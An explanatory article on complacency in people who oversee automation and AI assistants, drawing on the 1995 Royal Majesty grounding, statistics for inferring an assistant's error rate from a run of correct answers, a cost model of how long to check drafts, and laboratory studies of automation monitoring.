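# Complacency after long runs of correct answers from AI

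## What complacency is and why a good record can cause it

In research on how people work with machines, complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and missing errors as a result. This research first focused on pilots and other people who monitor automated equipment, and it now extends to people who use AI assistants. A good record is one suspected cause of complacency, because a person who has seen a hundred correct answers in a row has little visible reason to check the next one carefully.

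### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Her officers believed she was about 17 miles from where she grounded. No one was killed or injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to the GPS receiver's antenna cable, which had disconnected about 52 minutes after the ship left port.

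Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. The receiver signalled the change only with a one-second burst of chirps and the small letters SOL and DR on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognise the switch, so it kept steering by the estimates. The map on the radar display continued to show the ship on its intended track while wind and sea carried the ship west, until it ran aground about 34 hours after departure.

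The officers still made some checks. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot would match the map on the screen even if the GPS was wrong. The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. But the GPS was now doing dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions matched and the alarm did not sound. A separate receiver for Loran-C, a radio system with stations on land, showed the right position at the site of the grounding. The second officer, who had the last watch, saw it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to check the GPS.

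The officers could also have seen from the bridge that something was wrong. The chief officer picked up a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but did not confirm it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, well to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights to him, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

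The NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had proved reliable over three and a half years. The crew did know of short episodes, which they called "chopping", when the GPS signal degraded, the map jumped about the screen and the alarm usually went off. Experience had therefore taught the officers that GPS failures were easy to notice, and this held true until the voyage the NTSB investigated. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never failed, and had suggested automating the supervision as well.

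### Complacency and its neighbours

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey identified three features of complacency: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance visibly suffers. The Royal Majesty case has all three features. The officers were responsible for watching the navigation system, good seamanship calls for more than one source of position, and the ship hit a shoal. Users of AI assistants mostly lack a ready-made standard like the one seafarers had, and deciding how much checking a nearly faultless tool deserves is a problem in itself.

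Automation bias means using a machine's output in place of one's own search for information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more broadly, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when there is contrary evidence. One of its examples is the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

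Suppose a programmer reads every change an AI assistant makes to her code for a month, then starts to skim and lets through a change that deletes a security check. She has become complacent. By contrast, a paralegal who asks an assistant whether a judgment still stands, and never opens the database that would show a higher court has reversed it, displays automation bias, which can happen with the very first question. The two often occur together, as they did when the second officer stopped monitoring the GPS and relied on its map instead of his lookouts' reports.

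Trust is a person's belief that the system will help them reach their goal, while reliance is what they do with its output: accept it, check it or reject it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, draws on older automation research for the point that reliance depends on perceived risk and self-confidence as well as trust. An accountant may think an assistant excellent and still recompute every total because the auditor insists on it, and a student who thinks the same assistant unreliable may paste in its answer just before a deadline. Observing what people do is therefore a better way to measure reliance than asking them how much they trust the system.

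Kahn and colleagues sort the user's mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a lawyer asks an assistant to flag unusual clauses in a contract, it flags none, and she signs the contract without reading it. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction, as when the assistant gives the filing deadline as thirty days when it is twenty, and the lawyer files on day twenty-eight. Williams uses the same words for faults in the text itself, where a fabricated citation is a commission and a missing precedent is an omission. Calling those faults "fabrications" and "gaps" helps avoid confusion with the user's mistakes.

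### What researchers can count

The error rate is the share of the assistant's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the person notices. If an assistant gives *N* answers with error rate *e*, and its user has catch rate *c*, the number of errors that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose an assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a wary user catches 80 per cent of its errors. Over 1,000 answers, 20 errors get through. If a better assistant is wrong only 2 per cent of the time but the user stops checking altogether, 20 errors still get through. As this invented example shows, complacency can cancel out the whole benefit of a more accurate tool.

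Overreliance is accepting outputs that are wrong. How often a person catches errors is not enough to measure good use, because someone who rejects everything catches every error but gets no help from the machine. Williams therefore pairs this rate with how often the person accepts correct output.

Ground-truth feedback means learning the correct answer soon after making a decision. A weather forecaster gets it the next day. The officers of the Royal Majesty got it only when the ship ran aground, after 34 hours of wrong positions that looked the same from the bridge as those of the previous three and a half years. Without this feedback, a user cannot tell a run of correct answers from an apparent run, in which the user has merely noticed no errors. A good record could therefore reinforce itself. Someone who checks less notices fewer errors, so the apparent record improves and checking seems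 even less necessary.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are right. A well-calibrated assistant is correct about nine times in ten when it states 90 per cent confidence. Williams applies the word to the user, whose confidence in a tool should match what the tool can do. Stated confidence is one kind of uncertainty signal, which is anything in an answer that shows the user how likely the answer is to be wrong. The letters SOL and DR were also an accurate uncertainty signal, but all the watch officers testified that they had not seen them.

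### Why an AI answer is harder to watch than a gauge

An assistant's answer is harder to oversee than a gauge reading, for reasons that have little to do with the user's character. A gauge measures one quantity, and its operator can often check it against another instrument.

One is fluency, because a language model can produce a false sentence with the same grammar and assured tone as a true one. When the Royal Majesty's GPS malfunctioned, the map usually jerked around the screen and anyone could see that something was wrong. In its last failure, the output was smooth and plausible. Unless developers have trained a language model to indicate when it is uncertain, its failures tend to look like that one, and rarely like the earlier ones that set off alarms.

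The GPS had a good record at one job, but an AI assistant does many. Fifty good emails are very little evidence that an assistant will get tax law right, yet the user gets both from the same window in the same voice. Williams argues that a lawyer needs evidence about a particular tool on a particular task, rather than about AI tools in general. Studies cited there, which tested models that have since been replaced, found general-purpose systems wrong on 58 to 82 per cent of case-law questions and commercial legal research tools wrong or unsupported on 17 to 33 per cent. Even within one profession, a good experience with one product is weak grounds for trusting another.

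Checking also takes longer. A navigator can compare two sets of coordinates in seconds, but a lawyer checking a legal memorandum has to open and read each case. She can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up, but an omission gives her nothing to look up, and Williams concludes that the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is quicker and may catch some slips, but it has the same weakness as the ship's position alarm, because both readings come from the same source.

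### Does the word explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that complacency belongs in a scientific explanation at all. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made it their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion used as a theory. They argue that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that it can't be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

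The same problem arises with the ship. If we say the second officer ignored the lights because he was complacent, and our evidence that he was complacent is that he ignored the lights, the explanation is circular. It also leaves out the fact that the warning was in tiny letters in another room. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that the field put less weight on inferred states of mind and study the characteristics of human performance instead.

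In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied with a defence of three related concepts: situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around one), mental workload, and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of experiments supports each concept, and that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physiology and self-reports. They also argued that researchers can distinguish each concept from performance, so a claim about trust does more than redescribe the mistake. They rejected the charge that the concepts are unfalsifiable. Complacency is not one of the three, so the reply supports it only indirectly, through trust.

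The objection seems strong against blaming complacency after an accident, but much weaker against measuring it. Even the NTSB did not blame "overreliance" alone. Its statement of probable cause also lists the cruise line's failure to train its officers, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. An experimenter can do better than an investigator by setting the standard in advance, counting checks separately from caught errors, and giving different people machines with different records. If people whose assistant has made no mistakes then check as often as people whose assistant has made some, the idea that a good record causes complacency is false. Laboratory studies of automation have used roughly this design since the early 1990s.

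### Three explanations of a missed late error

Suppose a person has worked with an assistant for hours, every answer has been right, and then the person fails to notice a wrong one. The run of correct answers is one of at least three possible causes.

Each success makes the user trust the system more, and the user checks it less as the run of successes grows. In a 2016 email that Kahn and colleagues quote, Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, described something like this after trying the company's driver-assistance system: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

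Some people miss an error because they trusted the system highly from the start. They never checked much and would have missed the same error on the first day. Their trust may come from advertising, colleagues or another product. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first encountered a more capable automated system trusted other systems as much, though those might be less capable. If an experiment's only error comes near the end, researchers cannot distinguish these people from those who came to trust the system during the experiment.

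**Fatigue.** Attention flags with time at work, whatever the machine's record.

The explanations call for different remedies. A rest helps a tired person and does nothing for a trusting one, while an honest account of a tool's limits before first use is aimed at trust that was high from the start. They also predict different results, at least in their pure forms:

| When the wrong answer comes | Learned trust | High initial trust | Fatigue |
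|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first few answers | Likely catch | Likely miss | Likely catch |
| Late, after a clean run | Likely miss | Likely miss | Likely miss |
| Late, after several errors the user noticed | Likely catch | Depends on whether those errors lowered trust | Likely miss |
| After a clean run and then a rest | Likely miss | Likely miss | Likely catch |

All three make the same prediction in only one row, a run of correct answers followed by a late error, which is the arrangement closest to everyday experience.

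On the Royal Majesty, the NTSB ruled out fatigue. The second officer had slept about seven hours after his previous night watch and napped for two more before the last one. Learned trust plausibly explains the chief officer's conduct, since he had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on that bridge. It fits the second officer less well. He had joined the ship on 1 May and had stood watch alone only since 21 May, on the first integrated bridge he had ever worked. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, reports that he learned the system by reading the manuals, watching the other officers, and using the equipment under their supervision in routine conditions. Nearly all of the three and a half good years had passed before he came aboard, so he probably either picked up much of his confidence in the GPS from his colleagues or already had it when he arrived.

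## How much checking a run of correct answers justifies

The officers of the Royal Majesty had good reason to check their GPS less often than they would check an unproven instrument. Confirming a correct position takes time that a navigator could spend watching the radar or looking out the window. The officers cut their checking too far, but we can't say where the limit was without working out how much checking a reliable instrument needs.

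### Complacency needs a standard

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued, against the laboratory research on complacency, that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, and should look most often at those that fail often or whose failures do the most harm. Even an ideal observer would therefore look at a very reliable instrument only occasionally, and would miss a fault that came and went between looks. To show complacency, a researcher has to calculate how often an ideal observer would have looked, and then show that the person looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame the word implies. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their remark that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

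The ideal amount of checking is hard to calculate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to do so for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finding the one with the lowest penalty. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was. By that standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. Given Moray and Inagaki's argument, it is also odd that reliability should make no difference to the ideal. The calculated ideal evidently depends a great deal on which penalties the modeller includes.

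The ideal amount of checking depends at least on how often the AI assistant is wrong and how much harm a missed error would do. A run of correct answers is evidence only about how often the assistant is wrong.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a user knows nothing about an assistant except that it has answered *n* questions and got every one right. The classic estimate of its error rate goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. An assistant with error rate *e* gets *n* answers right in a row with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so a long run makes high error rates very unlikely and barely affects low ones. Weighting each possible rate by that probability and taking the average gives an expected error rate of

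1/(*n* + 2).

After 50 correct answers this is 1/52, or 1.9 per cent.

The error rate observed in a run of answers does not show how much higher the true rate could be. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small medical trials in which nobody has a side effect, gives the formula for an upper limit. If *e* is the true error rate and *n* is the number of answers, all correct, then solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *e* gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 50 answers, the limit is 5.8 per cent. An assistant with that error rate would still answer 50 questions without a mistake one time in twenty, so the run cannot rule out that rate at 95 per cent confidence.

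This limit is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that did not occur in trials, though it can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The limit is the highest error rate still compatible with the run, not a best guess. To show that the error rate is no higher than *e* takes about 3/*e* correct answers, all checked. That means about 300 answers for 1 per cent and about 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

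Very short runs prove almost nothing. In May 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster, England, had a near miss with a train. According to Aerossurance, they had walked back from the site safely once that day with trains running, so they assumed it would be safe to do it again after lunch. Laplace's formula gives an expected failure rate of one in three after a single success.

The track workers knew far more about railways than that one walk could teach them, and most users of an assistant also start with some idea of how good it is. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models this by treating an error rate the user has been told as equivalent to a fixed number of observed answers. If a warning of a 10 per cent error rate counts as 20 answers, 50 correct answers lower the user's estimate to 2.9 per cent. A true warning can lose most of its effect this way if the user happens to encounter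 no errors or fails to notice them.

The arithmetic so far is also valid only if each answer is an independent trial. Fifty questions about the same contract are not independent, because an assistant that has understood the contract once will probably go on understanding it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies this problem for a cautious assessor of software. It finds that, under some prior beliefs, a longer run without failure should make the assessor less confident that the software meets its target, because the successes fit a system that falls just short of it. That is an extreme case, but correlation between answers is a good reason to discount a run that came from one document or one conversation.

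### When nobody looked closely

The formulas assume that the user would have noticed any error. The same assumption can fail in medicine, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero harms.

If the AI's error rate is *e* and a user's catch rate is *c*, each answer has a chance of *e* × *c* of containing an error that she notices. After fifty answers in which she notices no error, the upper limit on *e* × *c* is 5.8 per cent, so the upper limit on *e* is 5.8 per cent divided by *c*. For a user who notices only a fifth of errors, that limit is about 29 per cent, and the expected error rate is 9.6 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for a user who notices every error.

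| Answers with no error noticed | Expected error rate if she notices every error | Upper limit (95% confidence) if she notices every error | Upper limit if she notices one error in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% | none |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.8% | 29% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 15% |
| 352 | 0.3% | 0.85% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The top row has no limit in the last column because a user with that catch rate would have an 11 per cent chance of missing every error even if all ten of the assistant's answers were wrong.

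In practice the catch rate probably falls during the run. A user might check the first 10 answers thoroughly enough to catch any error, read the next 20 well enough to catch half, and skim the last 70, catching a tenth. When errors are rare, each answer counts as a fraction of a careful check roughly equal to her chance of catching an error in it. The first 10 answers therefore count as 10 careful checks, the next 20 as 10, and the last 70 as only 7, for a total of 27. That puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 11 per cent, though she may feel entitled to the 3 per cent that a hundred carefully checked answers would support.

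To learn her own catch rate she needs ground-truth feedback, or somebody who plants errors and tells her afterwards how many got past her.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Even a run that the user checked perfectly is evidence only about questions like those in it. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 0.5 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of hard ones. It will answer 50 easy questions without a mistake 78 per cent of the time, yet be wrong on one in five of the hard questions that follow. If 2 of the 50 questions were hard and the assistant answered both correctly, the same formula as before allows for an error rate on hard questions of up to 78 per cent.

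In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models this unevenness by picturing an AI system's knowledge as the pylons of a bridge, with planks between them that sag more the longer the span. If half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But 80 per cent of a walk across the bridge is on the long spans, so the average span underfoot, weighted by distance, is 6.8 metres. Test scores that give each gap in a system's knowledge equal weight therefore make the system look safer to use than it is. If the pylons are scattered at random, the gap that a user's task falls into is on average twice as long as the average gap. Adding pylons shortens the spans but keeps their proportions the same, which is one way to explain how better systems can still produce surprising failures.

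A user who keeps asking the same kinds of questions gets a fair sample of the AI's gaps that matter to her. She risks overconfidence if her work changes and she trusts the AI as much as before. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, calculates how much confidence can justifiably carry over. In its numerical example, an assessor has 200 failure-free scenarios from a new setting and adds a record from an old one. As the old record grows from zero to 1,000 failure-free scenarios, confidence rises from 84 to about 90 per cent and then levels off. Further success in the old setting cannot raise it past a limit that depends on what the assessor believed beforehand about the car and the two settings.

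### The error rate below which checking does not pay

A user who has a fair idea of the error rate still has to turn it into minutes of checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does this with a model borrowed from the theory of search that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Koopman considered an observer who looks steadily for a target without any growing sense of where it is. Each new minute then brings the same chance of finding a target still hidden, and the chance of not having found it yet decays exponentially. Lijo applies this to someone looking for an error in a draft. If there is one, the chance of catching it within *V* minutes is

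*c* = 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*),

where *k* is the average time needed to find an error that is there. With *k* at 5 minutes, five minutes of checking catch 63 per cent of errors, ten minutes 86 per cent and fifteen minutes 95 per cent. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

Say that an error costs *R* minutes to repair if the user finds it and *L* minutes to deal with later if she does not. The expected total cost of a draft, apart from the time it takes to ask for it, is

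*V* + *e* × [*c* × *R* + (1 − *c*) × *L*].

A minute of checking is worth it if it saves more than a minute on average. At the start, the user finds errors at a rate of *e*/*k* per minute, and each one she finds saves *L* − *R* minutes. So even the first minute of checking is a waste unless the error rate is higher than

*t* = *k*/(*L* − *R*).

In Lijo's worked example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair, and 600 to unwind if the user misses it. The threshold for checking is then 5/590, or 0.85 per cent, so a user in this situation should check the assistant only if it is wrong more often than that.

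Above the threshold, the best amount of checking is *k* × ln(*e*/*t*) minutes. That comes to about 12 minutes per draft when the assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 4 minutes at 2 per cent, and less than a minute at 1 per cent. With these checking times, the share of drafts that go out with an error is always *t*, 0.85 per cent here, whatever the assistant's error rate, because the user keeps checking until the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute. In this model, a better assistant makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough to need no checking.

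Easier checking does improve accuracy. If links to sources cut the time to find an error from 5 minutes to 1, the threshold drops to 0.17 per cent, and a fifth as many errors get through.

The model also supports Moray and Inagaki's warning about missed faults. The best catch rate is 1 − *t*/*e*. With these costs, that is 92 per cent for an assistant that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 58 per cent for one that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent for one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. A user who misses 85 per cent of a very good assistant's errors may therefore be checking exactly as much as she should, and we can't call her complacent without knowing the stakes.

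### When can she stop?

Users don't know an assistant's true error rate, so a user who wants to stop checking has to establish that it is below the threshold *t*. By the rule of three, this takes about 3/*t* audited drafts with no errors found. In Lijo's example, the exact number is 352 clean drafts in a row on the same kind of task. If an audit that catches 95 per cent of errors takes 15 minutes a draft, checking them all takes about 88 hours. If audits catch only a fifth of errors, the user would need nearly 1,800 of them.

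Even an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, which is comfortably good enough, would pass the test of 352 drafts without a mistake only 17 per cent of the time. The test is also stricter than the rest of the model. A user who only wants to save minutes on average should care about the expected error rate, which by Laplace's formula falls to 0.85 per cent after 116 clean drafts. Checking the other 236 guards against the possibility that the assistant was just lucky. That may well be worth doing, but then the user is weighing more than average minutes.

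Another reason to keep checking occasionally is that a user who stops would never find out that the assistant had got worse or the questions harder. Lijo's model leaves out this benefit, because in it a check is useful only for the draft at hand. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, suggests that as agents improve, checking becomes less a way to catch frequent errors and more a way to keep trust calibrated. It also proposes studying compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is thought to be.

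### What misplaced trust costs

Now suppose the user believes that the assistant is ten times more reliable than it is. She checks less, finishes sooner and lets more errors through. Lijo calls this "faster and worse", and derives a formula for the damage. If she underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still does some checking, she loses

*k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes per draft compared with someone whose belief is accurate. The same formula covers a user who is too suspicious, with *m* below 1. The table applies it to Lijo's costs at two error rates.

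| True error rate | What the user believes | Checking per draft | Drafts that go out with an error | Minutes lost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5% | 33.5 |
| 10% | 100% | 23.9 min | 0.08% | 7.0 |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.2% | none | 2% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 20% | 15.8 min | 0.08% | 7.0 |

When the assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a user who trusts it ten times too much loses almost five times as much time as one who trusts it ten times too little. The trusting user saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but she skips the early minutes, when most errors turn up. She misses 7.6 more errors per hundred drafts, and since each missed error takes up 590 minutes, she loses 45 minutes per draft. The suspicious user spends an extra 11.5 minutes at the end of the search, when hardly any errors are left to find.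 She catches 0.76 more errors per hundred drafts, which saves only 4.5 minutes per draft.

Lijo concludes that it is better to err on the side of paranoia. That advice depends on the assistant being fairly bad for the stakes involved. When the assistant is good and the stakes are moderate, too much suspicion is the worse mistake. At an error rate of 2 per cent, for example, a trusting user can do no worse than skip checking, and she should have checked for only 4 minutes anyway. With these figures, the two mistakes are equally bad at an error rate of about 3 per cent. If a missed error lost the user 6,000 minutes instead of 600, however, the threshold would fall to 0.08 per cent, and trusting the 2 per cent assistant too much would again be much worse than being too suspicious of it.

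An apparent run of correct answers can produce this kind of over-trust. A user who notices only a fifth of errors, sees none in 50 answers and takes the run at face value will estimate the error rate at 1.9 per cent, when she should expect 9.6 per cent. If the true rate is 9.6 per cent, she will spend about 8 fewer minutes on each draft but lose about 12 minutes overall. She will see the saving immediately, but the loss may fall on someone else much later.

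### Whose stakes?

A rational user can check too little when someone else bears most of the loss from an error. Suppose an error loses the client 600 minutes but the person checking only 60. She gains from checking only if the error rate is above 5/50, or 10 per cent, so she has no reason of her own to check an assistant that is wrong 8 per cent of the time. If the client's time is counted too, she should spend 11 minutes checking every draft.

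*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more generally. A worker chooses how much of a job to hand to an AI system and how hard to verify the result, while the employer cares about errors more, or differently. For any given level of verification, the worker's benefit is linear in the share handed over, so the best share is either nothing or everything. A small difference in how well two workers spot errors can therefore lead one of them to hand over everything without checking it. That worker is no worse off by her own reckoning, but the employer may get worse work from her than before it had AI, even though nobody in the model is biased or misjudges the AI. Under the definition used here, she is complacent if the employer's stakes are the ones that count. Telling her to trust the AI less would not help, because she already estimates its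 error rate correctly.

### How far the model can be trusted

Lijo's simple formulas assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that search follows Koopman's exponential law, and that repairs work. They also assume that the user minimises expected minutes, including other people's, given what she believes about the error rate, and that she decides in advance how long to check and reads on to the end even if she finds something. The model also leaves out false alarms and risk aversion.

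The result that the same share of errors always gets through depends on two of the assumptions. When Lijo replaced the exponential law with other search curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of errors getting through varied. If users stop at the first error they find, that share is 0.84 per cent for an assistant that is wrong 2 per cent of the time and 0.60 per cent for one that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so a slightly larger share gets through with the better assistant. But the "faster and worse" result holds for any search curve, as long as the other assumptions hold. A user who underestimates the error rate never checks more than one who has it right, and never lets fewer errors through.

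This is one author's model. Lijo tested two of its predictions on AI reviewers but collected no data on people. Lijo does cite an experiment with management consultants whose results look like over-trust. The experimenters picked a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that AI handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 per cent of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those given GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, and an overview of how to prompt it were right 60 per cent of the time and took 26.2 minutes. But consultants who knew GPT-4's exact error rate might also have checked very little if they had little to lose from a wrong answer, and Lijo concedes that the published data cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by varying the stakes or by telling people the error rate.

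## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation

Researchers have mostly used simulated cockpits and radar screens to test whether a machine's track record affects how well people monitor it. One of the earliest studies found almost no complacency.

### Two failures in two hours

For *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) asked 40 students to each watch a simulated radar screen for two hours at a US Federal Aviation Administration laboratory in Oklahoma City. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path, which meant continually comparing altitude numbers. A computer aid announced such pairs to half of the students. The researchers warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs. It missed two, one about fifteen minutes into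 the session and one near the end.

The results did not match the researchers' expectation that the aided students would depend on the aid more and more, and so do worse than the unaided ones, especially at the end.

| | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aided students who caught it | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Unaided students who caught the same event | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to catch it, aided | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
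| Average time to catch it, unaided | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Both groups missed more at the end, and the increase was nearly the same in each. Because the decline appeared both with and without an aid, it looks like fatigue. Both groups also rated themselves much more tired and bored after the two hours than before.

With 20 students in each group, the experiment was too small to be conclusive. The late results are compatible with the aided group catching anywhere from about 30 percentage points fewer failures than the other group to about 20 points more. The second failure also didn't follow a clean record, because every aided student had already caught the first, and the aid had given only about 17 correct alerts since. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that their students had stayed alert because the instructions described them as the computer's backup. They thought that only long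 field studies, with rare failures inserted into realistic work, could show how a very reliable system affects a controller.

### Steady and changeable machines

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a simplified flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. Participants kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, kept fuel tanks level by switching pumps on and off, and supervised the automation that handled four engine gauges. When a pointer strayed, the automation usually corrected it. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The fault then disappeared without any message, so participants got no feedback on the failures they missed.

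An earlier account of the experiment, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes 24 participants and 16 gauge faults in each ten-minute block. For half of the participants, the automation corrected the same number of faults in every block, 14 for some and 9 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block, so both halves faced the same number of failures on average.

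People whose automation varied in reliability caught 82 per cent of its failures, compared with 33 per cent for people whose automation had constant reliability. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the gap was plain after about twenty. The participants must have learned something about their machine, because everyone worked equally long at the same tasks, which rules out fatigue, and began with the same briefing, which rules out trust that was high from the start.

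People whose steady automation corrected only 9 of 16 faults did about as badly as those whose automation corrected 14, so they had not simply learned that the machine was good. Even someone who caught just a third of the less reliable machine's failures would have seen it fail about twice every ten minutes. The researchers' explanation was "premature cognitive commitment", the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for a view of a device that a person forms on first meeting it and that hardens with repetition. By this explanation, people settle on a view of a machine if its reliability is steady, but not if it keeps changing.

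Only about six people used each kind of constant-reliability automation, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between more and less reliable machines. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review for the research organisation MITRE (Gawron, 2019), reports that a later experiment from the same laboratory did find that people caught fewer failures as reliability rose. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on complacency, reports a similar result and adds that people missed more with even the least reliable automation than when they did the task by hand.

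In a related study that Gawron describes, people who looked after the gauges themselves caught 70 per cent of malfunctions, while people with automation caught under 40 per cent. Automation therefore lowered the catch rate by a little over 30 points. People missed the other 30 per cent even without automation because they had three things to do at once. The instructions probably contributed to the misses too, since the researchers told everyone that the gauges were automated and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks while still supervising the gauges.

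When Parasuraman and his colleagues removed the other two tasks, people caught nearly every failure, regardless of how the automation behaved. This partly explains the earlier null result, because Thackray and Touchstone's students had only a radar screen to watch.

### When the machine fails only once

The experiments so far used automation that misses one fault in eight. No airline would install such a machine, so the results may not apply to more reliable ones. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once in a session. About half of the participants caught that failure when they had other tasks to do, and fewer caught it when it came late than when it came early. So complacency, or something that looks like it, occurs even when automation is almost perfect. The effect of timing is harder to interpret because either learned trust or fatigue could explain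 it.

Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, comes closer to separating learning from fatigue. Participants flew a manual task and watched simulated aircraft displays, and the second of two experiments had three sessions in which the automation failed once. Their monitoring of the most reliable systems kept getting worse with experience. Breaks between sessions should have relieved tiredness, so this is better evidence of learning than a decline within one session, although boredom with the task could also build up across sessions. The decline was greatest for displays that took more thought to read. These experiments, published in a journal as Bailey and Scerbo (2007), are among the few that follow people beyond one visit.

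A newer experiment, reported in *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), added eye-tracking and tested false alarms as well as missed targets. More than 70 people spent 40 minutes supervising three automated search feeds. The automation made only two mistakes, missing one target and flagging one thing that was not a target. Only 34 per cent of people caught the missed target, and 67 per cent caught the false alarm. The 34 per cent figure is lower than the one from 1996, but the two tasks are too different to conclude that people have become worse at monitoring automation.

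No published experiment seems to have made all the comparisons needed to separate the effects of learned trust, high initial trust and fatigue. The existing experiments show that people often miss a single failure, and they make learned trust a likely cause, but they do not establish how many correct outputs it takes to build that trust.

### Pilots, controllers and drivers

Pilots who supervised the automated gauges on a simulated instrument panel did better than the students, who had little at stake and no professional habits. But the pilots still caught under 60 per cent of failures, by Gawron's account.

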